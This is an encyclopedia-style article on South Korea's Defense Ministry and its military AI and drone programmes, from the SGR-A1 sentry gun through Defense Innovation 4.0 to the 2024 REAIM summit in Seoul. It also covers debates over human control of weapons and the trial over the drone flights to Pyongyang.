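# South Korea's Ministry of National Defense: military AI strategy and the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul

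## South Korea's shrinking army and its first armed robots, to 2022

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (MND) sets military policy for a country that is still technically at war with North Korea, because no peace treaty followed the 1953 armistice. Since 2022 the ministry has been reorganising its forces around artificial intelligence and uncrewed systems under a reform plan called Defense Innovation 4.0. Over the same period South Korea has sponsored international norms on how armed forces may use such systems, and in September 2024 Seoul hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

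Other agencies share the work with the MND. The Agency for Defense Development (ADD), a state laboratory in Daejeon, does military research, and the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys the weapons. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles treaties and summits, so the officials who order armed robots do not lead the international talks about them.

Weapons can be roughly grouped by how far they act by themselves. Under remote control, a person finds the target through the machine's camera and fires. With human approval, which specialists call "human in the loop", the machine finds and proposes a target, and a person approves or rejects it. A machine that acts alone picks a target and attacks it without further orders. Specialists call this "human on the loop" if a supervisor can step in and stop the attack, and "human out of the loop" if nobody is supervising at the time.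 An autonomous weapon system usually means one that can act alone once somebody has activated it, though states dispute the exact definition.

### Fewer conscripts

South Korea fills its ranks by conscripting young men, and it is running short of them. In 2010, Popular Science put the force at 655,000, compared with more than a million in North Korea. About two years earlier, the military commentary site StrategyPage had put it at 680,000 and described a plan to cut it by more than a quarter within twelve years, to roughly 510,000. The force eventually fell below that, to 450,000 in July 2025, according to MND figures that the lawmaker Choo Mi-ae released that August. This was a fifth fewer troops than in 2019. Over the same six years, the number of men aged 20 fell 30%, to 230,000.

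The number of births limits how many men the army can draft in later decades. Statistics Korea, the government's statistical office, counted about 238,000 births in 2024. Roughly half were boys, so some 120,000 men will turn 20 in 2044, about half the 2025 number. Some of them will be excused from service on medical or other grounds. The office's central projection, from December 2023, is that the total population will fall from 51.7 million in 2022 to 36.2 million in 2072.

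The army has long looked to machines to make up for its shrinking numbers. In August 2026, Anadolu Ajansı cited a Korea Herald report that the army was studying repair robots, self-driving transport and drone deliveries because it had fewer people (*Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor*). Twenty years earlier, officials gave the same reason for a machine gun on a post.

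### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

The Commerce Ministry, not the MND, unveiled the SGR-A1 on 28 September 2006. A consortium under Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's arms maker, had developed it. A Commerce Ministry official told UPI (2006) that the robot could do sentry duty and help the army manage with fewer soldiers in the years ahead. The plan was to test the robots first, then deploy hundreds on the border and at other bases from late 2007. Defence officials expected this to free tens of thousands of soldiers from guard duty by 2011.

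The gun was stationary, and the Commerce Ministry gave its observation range as 2.4 miles (almost 4 km) by day and half that at night. It could tell a person from a vehicle at up to 1.2 miles in daylight, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*, which also mentioned an alarm and a choice of rubber bullets or a machine gun. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), an essay by a researcher at a Washington think tank, describes in more detail how the robot worked. Cameras and heat and motion detectors fed pattern-recognition software, which picked out an intruder. The robot could then issue a spoken warning and recognise a surrender, such as a dropped weapon and raised hands. If the intruder did not surrender, the robot's light machine gun could hit a target up to 800 metres away.

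The software could not tell a soldier from a civilian. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explained in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that sentry guns of this kind recognise people mainly by heat and movement. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the robot to treat any human in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between the two Koreas, as an enemy.

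Reports disagree about where the gun served. In July 2010 an MND spokesman confirmed that "our military has been testing such robots along the border" but declined to give details, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010). An unnamed military official told the Yonhap news agency that soldiers had installed a 400-million-won unit (about $330,000) at a guard post in the central DMZ that June. Army Technology added that the army would put the robots at guard posts along the whole 250-km zone if the tests, due to end that year, succeeded. The Stockholm institute SIPRI wrote in 2017 that the gun had never been fielded in the DMZ, that the army had tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that it was already retired. But SIPRI's reason for ruling out the DMZ was that the armistice forbids weapons there, which does not show that the army kept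 the gun out. The spokesman's statement is better evidence that a trial took place on or near the border. There is no comparable confirmation for the hundreds of robots promised in 2006.

Samsung Techwin always said the robot could not fire without a human order. Its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak stated in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures", and *Popular Science* had reported in 2007 that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button; Velez-Green quotes both. According to press accounts of the 2010 trial, an operator in a command centre gave the order to fire. The MND's spokesman described a unit with "firing" systems but did not say who fires.

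On the other side, Velez-Green lists a report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations, all of which credited the gun with an autonomous mode. He also relies on a 2007 remark by the head of Samsung's design team that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green reads "should" as an admission that the robot could make that decision. This is weak evidence, because the sentence fits a machine with no such mode just as well. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* quotes sales literature that calls the product a "remote controlled system", with automatic detection and a choice of automatic or manual tracking. SIPRI sided with the maker, though it qualified its account with "reportedly". It said that the gun alerted an operator, who took over, spoke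 to the intruder and decided whether to fire, and that each robot needed at least an operator and a commander.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the army ran the gun with human approval. It is unclear whether the hardware would have allowed more autonomy, but this may matter less than it seems, because human control can be just a setting, as it is on a second South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II. DODAAM designed that gun to carry out every step alone, from spoken challenge to shot. SIPRI found that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added modes. In one, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then fire it by hand. In another, the gun acts under human supervision, and in the last it acts without any. According to DODAAM, all the buyers had chosen the password mode.

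South Korea had already owned autonomous weapons for years. In 1997 it bought 100 Harpy drones, according to a factsheet by the campaign group Korea Peace Now (2020). The Harpy flies over a preset area and finds and destroys targets without human intervention. It is an anti-radiation weapon, which homes in on radar emissions. The sentry gun drew much more protest, probably because the Harpy targets radars rather than people.

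Velez-Green opposed banning the autonomous mode. He argued that one operator watching several guns could lose track if attackers came at many points at once, and that a gun that could fire without waiting for the operator would help deter attacks by making them more likely to fail. He thought the danger to innocent people was small because the DMZ has no civilians and most refugees from the North leave through China. In his view, anyone who walked into range could reasonably be considered a combatant.

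### The KAIST boycott of 2018

The next dispute was over the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence, which KAIST opened with the arms company Hanwha Systems on 20 February 2018. KAIST is South Korea's leading technical university and a long-standing partner of ADD. According to Fortune (2018), local media reported plans for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. In its own announcement, which it later deleted, KAIST mentioned command and decision systems and an unmanned submarine, according to IFLScience.

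Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST for clarity since early March. He then organised the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). More than fifty researchers from 30 countries signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would "not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They also objected to Hanwha itself over cluster munitions and the SGR-A1, whose maker the Hanwha group had bought in 2015.

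Shin immediately replied that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", according to NDTV. Walsh at first told Times Higher Education that the reply left "some questions unanswered" and that he had heard of four autonomous weapons projects at the centre (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*). But the signatories accepted Shin's reply within days, and by 9 April they had called off the boycott (Times Higher Education, *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, 2018).

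KAIST had given the researchers almost the exact pledge they asked for, but nobody defined "meaningful human control" or arranged for an outsider to check compliance. The pledge bound only KAIST; Hanwha Systems, ADD and the MND had made none. The centre kept all four of its declared tasks: command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects. Object-tracking software works equally well in a gun that waits for an order to fire and in one that does not. In letters to the signatories, Shin went further and disclaimed any intention to work on "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", according to The Korea Times (2018), but this covered only finished weapons, not their components.

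### Border surveillance failures, 2020 to 2022

The cameras on South Korea's border are unarmed, but they detect movement as a sentry gun does. A soldier at a screen then decides what moved. This arrangement failed publicly four times between July 2020 and January 2022.

In July 2020 a 24-year-old man who had earlier defected to the South returned to the North by water from Ganghwa Island, west of Seoul. Surveillance equipment captured him seven times. An inquiry by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarised in Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*, concluded that sentries had mistaken him for debris floating in the river. The Joint Chiefs dismissed the commander of the marine division responsible.

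In November 2020, a North Korean man climbed the barbed-wire fence in Goseong, at the eastern end of the border, without setting off its sensors. Troops took 14 hours to catch him, according to The Korea Times' *Military inspects security posture following North Korean's border crossing* (2020), and the Joint Chiefs began inspecting the system.

The best-documented case came on 16 February 2021, when a man in a wetsuit swam ashore in Goseong. Coastal cameras captured him five times between 1:05 and 1:38 a.m., according to the Joint Chiefs' timeline in Asia Economy's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*. Two alerts sounded in the situation room, but the soldiers there did not notice them. Cameras on a fence further inland caught him three more times from 4:12. Only the last two captures, at a guard post from 4:16, led anyone to identify him. The post then took half an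 hour to report to its superiors, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times*. Stars and Stripes reported that he had come in through a drainage pipe under the fence and that the inquiry faulted the division for not knowing the pipe existed. The army removed the division's general.

On New Year's Day 2022 someone climbed over the eastern fence, heading north. This time the cameras worked, the alarm sounded and six soldiers went to look. A general told lawmakers that the soldiers found no trace and that officials who replayed the video could not find the climber at first (Associated Press, 2022). A 17-member inquiry found that commanders on the spot then thought he was defecting to the South, which delayed the response, according to Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea*. The military believed he was the man who had come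 over the fence in November 2020, according to Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*.

In three of the four cases the equipment detected the person but soldiers misjudged the picture (Ganghwa), missed the alarm (Goseong), or responded to the alarm and drew the wrong conclusion (New Year's Day). Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the human is a tired conscript watching a bank of screens. These were all errors of omission. With a gun that needs human approval to fire, an operator who misses an alert lets an intruder through but kills nobody. The opposite mistake, approving a shot because the machine proposed it, is the one that matters for the law of war, and cases involving unarmed cameras cannot test for it.

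The same cases support Velez-Green's point about overstretched operators, but they also raise a problem for the argument. The people who got through on the eastern front were defectors, either to the North or from it, and a gun programmed to treat every human there as an enemy would have targeted them.

Procurement was partly to blame. The remote surveillance system grew out of a pilot project in the 2000s, and the contractors' equipment failed its test evaluation. The military then relaxed the requirements, and the MND promoted the system as perfect, according to Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* (August 2021).

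The authorities responded to the failures by buying more automation. In June 2021 DAPA announced fast-track purchases of an AI-based video and audio system and a rail-mounted camera robot, both for six-month border trials starting that autumn and winter (Dominguez and Cazalet 2021). In July Defence Minister Seo Wook and his commanders, with DAPA and ADD attending, decided to acquire AI-based uncrewed combat systems early and to set up a science and technology committee under the minister as the highest authority in the field. They also planned a course on future defence strategy for senior officials. The first class was to meet at KAIST, according to Yang's *Introduction of AI Unmanned Systems*.

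## Defense Innovation 4.0 and the forces built under it, 2022 to 2026

Yoon Suk Yeol became president in May 2022, and his government made an AI-based military one of its numbered policy commitments. Lee Jong-sup, his first defence minister, had to turn that commitment into a programme. *Analysis of the current status of development of core technologies* (Kim, 2023), a study by a researcher at a state institute for defence technology, reports that the services and agencies already had AI projects, but that these were uncoordinated and slow. In July 2022 the MND promised a defence AI centre and a three-stage model for developing the technology.

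In *국방혁신 4.0*, a 2022 paper introducing the new plan, the ministry's reform office argued that the reform under way since 2006 had made the forces lighter but had done little to make up for lost troops with better weapons. The office said the earlier reform had been too gradual and too broad to absorb new technology fast enough. It expected only 350,000 to 365,000 regular troops in 2040 if conscription stayed as it was.

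South Korea's Ministry of National Defense gives the "4.0" in Defense Innovation 4.0 two meanings. It refers to the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for AI, robotics and big data, and it marks the fourth major defence reform, after those of 1988, 1998 and 2006.

The government announced the basic plan in March 2023. It has five areas: defence against North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, military strategy, AI-based weapons, the structure and training of the forces, and research and procurement. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense promises AI-supported decisions, uncrewed strikes and a new strategic command to counter the missiles. The 2022 paper had put research and procurement first and included defence against the missiles under weapons. The ministry may have moved missile defence to the top because deterrence is easier to explain to voters than a new purchasing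 process, and the paper had called public support indispensable.

In April 2023 a presidential advisory council, not the MND, announced a separate plan with a similar name, covering defence science and technology from 2023 to 2037. Its main target was to raise research to 10% of the defence budget within five years, according to KED Global's *S.Korea to raise R&D's share of defense budget to 10%* (2023). This plan directs research spending, whereas Defense Innovation 4.0 reorganises the forces. The two overlap, since the science plan also includes combat robots and an AI command system that might issue orders.

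Kim counted 837 core-technology research projects under way or planned. Of these, 192 concerned AI or manned-unmanned teaming (crewed and uncrewed machines operating together), and they accounted for about 22% of the funding. In an expert survey that Kim cites, respondents estimated that South Korea was 4.1 years behind the United States in defence AI but only 2.4 years behind in civilian AI.

### The path towards autonomy

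South Korea's Ministry of National Defense lists three stages for its crewed and uncrewed forces. The first relies on remote control, the second pilots automation, and the third expands semi-automation and then achieves full automation. Each service tries the equipment in a pilot unit before other units get it. The ministry also wants to test and then extend an uncrewed guard system on the border, where soldiers had repeatedly misread camera footage.

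The ministry has a separate timetable for AI, summarised by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank. Software for analysing surveillance images was due by 2023. By 2027, uncrewed combat vehicles and boats were to have "semi-autonomous" AI that recognises and judges a situation. From 2028, the ministry planned "fully autonomous" AI that would also make decisions.

The published stages sound like a schedule for weapons that fire by themselves, and they do not exclude such weapons. Kim describes the last stage more modestly, as software that analyses the battle and works out the best course of action for a commander. His examples are decision support for air defence and route planning for vehicles. The stages do not specify whether a person must approve an attack once full automation arrives, which matters more for the law of war than the dates do.

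### Army TIGER, Navy Sea GHOST and the loyal wingman

In the army's programme, Army TIGER, a reconnaissance drone flies ahead and AI analyses its video in real time, according to Asia Economy's *Combat Systems Integrated with Advanced Technologies*. Attack drones then use that analysis to suppress the enemy, and infantry follow in wheeled armoured vehicles. All weapons, command posts and soldiers share the same information.

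Suppose the reconnaissance drone films a truck behind a ridge. Under remote control, a soldier watching the video identifies the truck as hostile and steers an attack drone into it. With semi-automation, the software marks the truck as a target and proposes a strike, which the soldier approves or rejects. With full automation, the software could send the target straight to the attack drone. As with the Super aEgis II gun, the same hardware could serve in all three cases. Asia Economy's account goes directly from the analysis to the strike, so it does not show whether the drone waits for approval.

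The army has tested this in stages. It planned combat experiments until 2023, then trial operations in 2024 and 2025 with two battalion-sized units in wheeled vehicles. In August 2022 the MND chose a regiment of the 25th Division as the pilot unit, according to Asia Economy's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*. The regiment was to combine control vehicles, uncrewed combat vehicles, attack helicopters and drones, and to measure their firepower and survivability. Completing these trials would not mean that the whole army had the equipment.

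The navy's programme is called Navy Sea GHOST. Its pilot unit, the 5th Flotilla, began with mine clearance, pairing crewed minehunters with autonomous detectors. This is probably the least controversial job in the plan, because the machines look for mines, not people, and keep crews further from the explosives. Attack drones at sea have gone less well. *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形* (刘, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a South Korean loitering munition (a circling attack drone, like the Harpy) fell into the sea after each of two launches from the amphibious ship Marado. The article appeared in a Chinese military newspaper critical of South Korea's build-up, so its judgements need more caution than its technical details.

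The air force wants a "loyal wingman", a jet drone that flies with a crewed fighter and takes on the more dangerous tasks. Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), which makes the country's fighters, paid for its own demonstrator, the 150-kg AAP, and first flew it in October 2025. An AI pilot flies the drone. In autumn 2026 KAI announced that the AAP had flown in formation with a crewed FA-50 light fighter for the first time. The two aircraft flew 9 to 30 metres apart for about 20 minutes, at roughly 360 km/h.

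In the next step, the fighter's pilot commands the drone from the cockpit. KAI scheduled a second formation flight for December 2026 and hopes to fly at least four drones together within three years. The technology is later to move to the two-seat KF-21 fighter and a stealthier drone, LOWUS, which Korean Air and ADD are developing for reconnaissance, jamming and strikes. LOWUS's teaming tests should start around 2027. The fighter's crew would direct the mission, but Liu does not specify who would release the drone's weapons. Full autonomy in the air from 2028 looks unlikely because the teaming tests are still ahead.

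All three programmes also need radio links that keep working in combat. The first recommendation in *유･무인복합체계(MUM-T) 발전방향에 대한 소고* (나 and 김, 2024), a paper from the state think tank KIDA, is for links that can carry video under any battlefield conditions. A remotely controlled drone is useless if its link fails, so the forces have a practical reason to want more autonomy, whatever their policy on human approval.

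### Research, data, training and purchasing

The promised Defense AI Center opened at ADD in Daejeon in April 2024, under Lee's successor Shin Won-sik. It had about 110 civilian and military staff, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*. They were to work on manned-unmanned teaming and battlefield awareness, and to adapt civilian AI for military use. At the opening, the MND and the science ministry also agreed to cooperate on AI, semiconductors, space and cyberspace.

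Data has been harder to arrange than laboratories. In July 2024 the ministry introduced its own language model, GeDAI, to help staff find information. *ROK Defense M&S in the Age of Hyperscale AI* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), a paper on military simulation, describes the obstacles to more ambitious uses. Closed military networks keep out open-source tools and public datasets. The forces have plenty of data on their own drones but little on the enemy's. A researcher needs many officials' approval to import outside software and is personally accountable if it causes a security breach, so people keep using what they already know. Kim had complained about the same network rules a year earlier and thought the ministry's schedule for relaxing them, which ran to 2027, was too slow.

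For computing, the ministry plans a Defense AI Data Center that would pool the processors the services and agencies now hold separately. In October 2026 it was only preparing to commission the planning study, due in the second half of 2027, according to *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수* (강, 2026).

The defence and science ministries aimed to train 50,000 digitally skilled soldiers and 1,000 military specialists by 2026, according to Lim's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Ministry of National Defense to Train*. The 50,000 are people who will work in industry after their discharge, so that target is a poor measure of the forces' own expertise. Officers study AI at two civilian graduate schools.

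The ministry has been most openly critical of its own purchasing. DAPA had a fast-track scheme even before the plan, and in one round it spent 26 billion won (about $23 million) on 12 items, some of them remote-controlled or self-driving, according to 다음뉴스's *Autonomous or remote controlled, these defense products got us covered*. But Kim put the normal route from requirement to production at five years or more, and a security check alone could take over three months. In November 2026 a defence official still called delays in fielding drones and AI "a serious problem" and blamed the procedures in procurement law, according to *Korea replaces drone command with smaller, specialized headquarters* (Bahk, 2026). The ministry wants a separate law for such equipment and a list of pre-approved commercial drones, modelled on the American Blue UAS scheme.

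Domestic firms have meanwhile moved into the market. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, set up its first purely military team in June 2026. ADD chose NC AI and the tank maker Hyundai Rotem to develop a simulator and modular robots. Hyundai Rotem has also signed preliminary agreements with two American companies. It agreed with Shield AI in October 2025 to work on drones that can carry out missions autonomously (Asia Economy, *Hyundai Rotem Signs MOU with U.S. Shield AI*, 2025), and it plans a joint AI command system with Anduril for manned-unmanned teams (Financial News, 2026).

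### The Drone Operations Command and martial law

The MND created the Drone Operations Command in 2023. The services kept most reconnaissance drones, and the new command focused on strikes. Kim Yong-hyun became defence minister in September 2024, the month of the Seoul summit on responsible military AI. Around October, the command sent drones to Pyongyang, and one crashed near the city. Special prosecutors later said the crash exposed secret information about military operations and equipment, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

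Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly revoked it within hours. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years in the insurrection case (The Straits Times, *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*, 2026). The drone flights led to a separate trial, on charges of benefiting the enemy and abuse of authority. Prosecutors argued that Yoon wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court agreed about his motive but shortened the sentences, cutting Yoon's by seven years to 23 (최, *윤석열, ‘북한 무인기 작전’ 혐의 2심 징역 23년…7년 감형*, 2026).

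| Defendant | Post at the time of the flights | First verdict, June 2026 | Appeal, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | 30 years | 23 years |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years | 23 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of military counterintelligence | 15 years | 10 years |
| Kim Yong-dae | Head of the Drone Operations Command | 3 years, suspended for 5 | 2 years 6 months, suspended for 4 |

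The High Court read the offence of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the trial court, holding that it requires actual damage to the country's military interests, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Reports differ on how the judges applied this test. *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* (박, 2026) reports that they found no actual damage. *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年* (张 and 孙, 2026) reports that they upheld Yoon's conviction for the offence, acquitted him on some counts and found that the drone flights had harmed military interests in several ways. The reports are compatible if the finding of no damage applied only to the counts on which he was acquitted.

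None of the charges concerned autonomy. The president approved the flights and a military command carried them out, so a rule requiring human control over drones would not have stopped them.

On 1 November 2026, a Defense Drone Headquarters replaced the command in a restructuring the ministry had announced in June. It has 100 staff, compared with about 280 at the command. The new body plans requirements, tests technology and helps with purchases, but commands no combat units. Those units go to the army, air force and marines, which now handle both reconnaissance and strikes, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff coordinate them.

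The ministry gave military reasons for the change. Officials said drone strikes work better alongside artillery and aircraft, and that Ukraine had moved its drones from special units into ordinary brigades and battalions. "Its mission is changing, not shrinking," one official told reporters, according to Bahk (2026), in *Korea overhauls UAV command structure, plans drone training for all soldiers*. The press was quicker to bring up the drone infiltration of Pyongyang, which appears in the headline of 서울신문's *‘평양 무인기 침투’ 드론사, 국방드론본부로 개편* (2026). The military case is plausible by itself, but the scandal must have made the command easier to abolish.

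The ministry wants drones to become ordinary equipment. It plans to buy more than 20,000 cheap expendable drones and to train 500,000 service members to fly drones, with about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and 60,000 by 2029. An official said 500,000 was the size of the military, although the ministry had counted 450,000 a year earlier. 刘 doubts that there are enough instructors and warns that letting platoons and squads launch their own drones could cause airspace conflicts and friendly fire.

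### What the next government kept

An acting minister ran the MND after Kim Yong-hyun left office. Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 presidential election and appointed Ahn Gyu-back as minister. Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, was the fifth minister since the plan began. Lee nominated him in August 2026 (Park, 2026, *Lee nominates 6 ministers in Cabinet reshuffle*) and approved his appointment on 22 September (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee approves appointments of finance, defense, land minister nominees*).

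The Asan Institute had warned that a defence reform must be convincing enough to survive a change of government every five years. It expected Defense Innovation 4.0 to last because Yoon's predecessor, Moon Jae-in, had already started on manned-unmanned teaming. So far the content seems to have lasted, though the name has not. In September 2025, Ahn's ministry formed a task force to write a new reform plan running to 2040. The plan is again a response to North Korea and a shortage of young men, and it again calls for more manned-unmanned teaming, according to Укрінформ's *Міністр оборони Південної Кореї закликав до якнайшвидших реформ в армії*. It would also hand more non-combat work to contractors.

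The 2027 budget also raises funding for AI and manned-unmanned teaming from 496.8 billion won to 772.7 billion, by 刘's figures. The increase is more than half, but the new total is still only about 1% of the 73.3 trillion won defence budget. The new government has dropped parts of the earlier plan, most clearly the central strike command, and officials now talk about "AX" (AI transformation) instead of "4.0".

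### The five regional hubs

Kang opened the first of five planned "Defense AX hubs" on 12 October 2026 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Joint Chiefs and the services work with civilian partners at the hubs so that soldiers can bring problems and field experience to universities and companies, according to 오 (2026), in *국방부, 첫 '국방 AX 거점' 판교에 개소*. ADD's AI centre, a state laboratory with its own research staff, had opened two and a half years earlier, although Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, called the Pangyo hub the country's first defence AI centre.

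The army runs its Pangyo hub with Ajou University. The hub will collect data to train humanoid and many-legged robots for clearing mines, disposing of bombs and detecting dangerous chemicals. The hub in Yongsan, central Seoul, will use classified data for command and control, and Busan's will work on maritime logistics. In Daejeon, KAIST will support research on agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks by itself. KAIST's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons will be hard to apply to such general-purpose software. The air force's hub in Yangjae, southern Seoul, will specialise in automated target recognition. It opened on 28 October and aims to find five projects a year until 2030, according to 이데일리's *서울시·공군, AI 국방 협력 거점 가동…2030년까지 AX 과제 연 5개 발굴* (2026).

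The budget for shared infrastructure is small, at roughly 1 billion won per hub per year. Hannam University will receive 26.8 billion won over five years to build and run common AI systems for all five hubs, according to 양 (2026), in *한남대, 268억 규모 '국방 AI 인재양성사업' 주관기관 선정*. But the organisers of a 3 December event in Seongnam, the city that includes Pangyo, said they wanted to cut defence technology development from 10–15 years to 18–24 months, as 김 (2026) reported in *국방 기술 개발 10년서 2년으로…성남·판교가 이끈다*. Joint work at the hubs may well speed up research and testing, but it cannot shorten the purchasing procedures that the ministry blames for its delays. In November the ministry was still seeking the law to change those procedures.

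## The Hague and Seoul summits and the Blueprint for Action, 2023 and 2024

South Korea's foreign minister closed the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, weeks before the government announced the basic plan for Defense Innovation 4.0. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the series to widen the debate on military AI, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school that helped to prepare the second summit. Before the series began, governments had mostly discussed lethal autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. Those talks hardly touched on other military uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies and advising commanders.

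The summit grew out of an agreement that President Yoon and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte signed in Seoul in November 2022, as Kang (2023) reported in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*. The Dutch ambassador to South Korea presented the summit as an example of how smaller and medium-sized countries can start international discussions.

In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (2023), the foreign minister explained South Korea's interest, mentioning North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. He said AI posed a new kind of control problem because it is mainly invisible software, and he expected countries to resist any controls that kept latecomers from developing their own AI. South Korea had reason to worry about such controls too, because it was well behind the United States in defence AI.

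### The Call to Action and the Political Declaration

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the Hague summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government counted about 2,000 delegates and announced a Global Commission of experts to work out definitions and recommendations.

Governments agreed a Call to Action, which REAIM published as a list of 25 points. Endorsers committed to keeping humans responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI, and agreed that military users should understand a system's limits. They invited states to write national strategies, companies to share good practice and academics to do more research. In point 8 they recognised that forces may be at a disadvantage if they adopt AI late, but may cause harm by accident if they adopt it before enough testing.

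Little of this was hard to accept, and China was among the endorsers. Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, puts their number at around 60, while RSIS puts it at more than 50.

On the summit's second day, the United States unveiled a separate text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its ten measures are not legally binding either, but endorsers commit to carrying them out and publishing appropriate information about how they do so. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration covers weapons, software that advises commanders, and even payroll systems. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

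Park welcomed the American effort in February but did not join it. South Korea had endorsed the Declaration by 13 November 2023, when the State Department named it among 46 participating countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*. China and Russia were not on the list. The number of endorsers had risen to 54 by March 2024, when they met in the United States and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

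### Organising the Seoul summit

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the second summit, held on 9 and 10 September 2024. The foreign ministry took the lead. Its ambassador Lee Won Ik headed the preparatory team and chaired a planning meeting in June with the MND, ADD, the three services and others, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). At the summit, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul chaired the ministers' roundtable and Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun gave the keynote speech.

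Three months before his part in the martial law crisis, Kim called AI a "double-edged sword" and said his ministry would work with other countries to ensure that military AI met ethical standards, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). The MND had scheduled two defence meetings for the same week, so many of the officials it wanted to see were already in Seoul.

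The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit. The first three sent their defence ministers and the United Kingdom sent a senior defence official, according to the foreign ministry's *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024).

Before the summit, the organisers held five regional consultations, which a foreign ministry release on Publicnow (2024) lists:

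- Asia, in Singapore, 26–27 February
- Southeast Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia, in Türkiye, 22–23 May
- Europe and North America, online, 30 May
- Africa, in Kenya, 5–6 June
- Latin America and the Caribbean, in Santiago, 13–14 June

RSIS thought the most important feature of the regional consultations was that smaller and poorer countries got a say. China and India both took part in the Singapore consultation, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024).

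The Seoul summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Officers, officials, academics and arms manufacturers spoke at three plenaries and 47 smaller sessions. The speakers included the chief of the South Korean air force and the head of AI at Lockheed Martin.

At the Seoul summit, South Korea marketed military AI to some of the governments it was asking to endorse limits on it. South Korean companies demonstrated the technology in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel, and models of the KF-21, the fighter that is eventually supposed to command drones, were on display at the venue. In *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), the foreign ministry wrote that the companies learned about responsible AI and promoted their products to visitors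 from around the world.

The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea held with the United Kingdom in May 2024, was separate from REAIM and dealt with the safety of civilian AI. AI companies made voluntary safety promises there, whereas REAIM sought commitments from governments about their armed forces.

### What the Blueprint commits states to

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has 20 points in three parts. Points 1 to 6 concern peace and security, including the possibility that AI could help protect civilians and verify arms control but also feed arms races, miscalculation and escalation. Points 7 to 12 cover putting responsible AI into practice. Points 13 to 20 cover future governance, with promises of more dialogue and of help for countries that lack expertise. The Blueprint is not legally binding, and the political force of each point depends largely on its verb.

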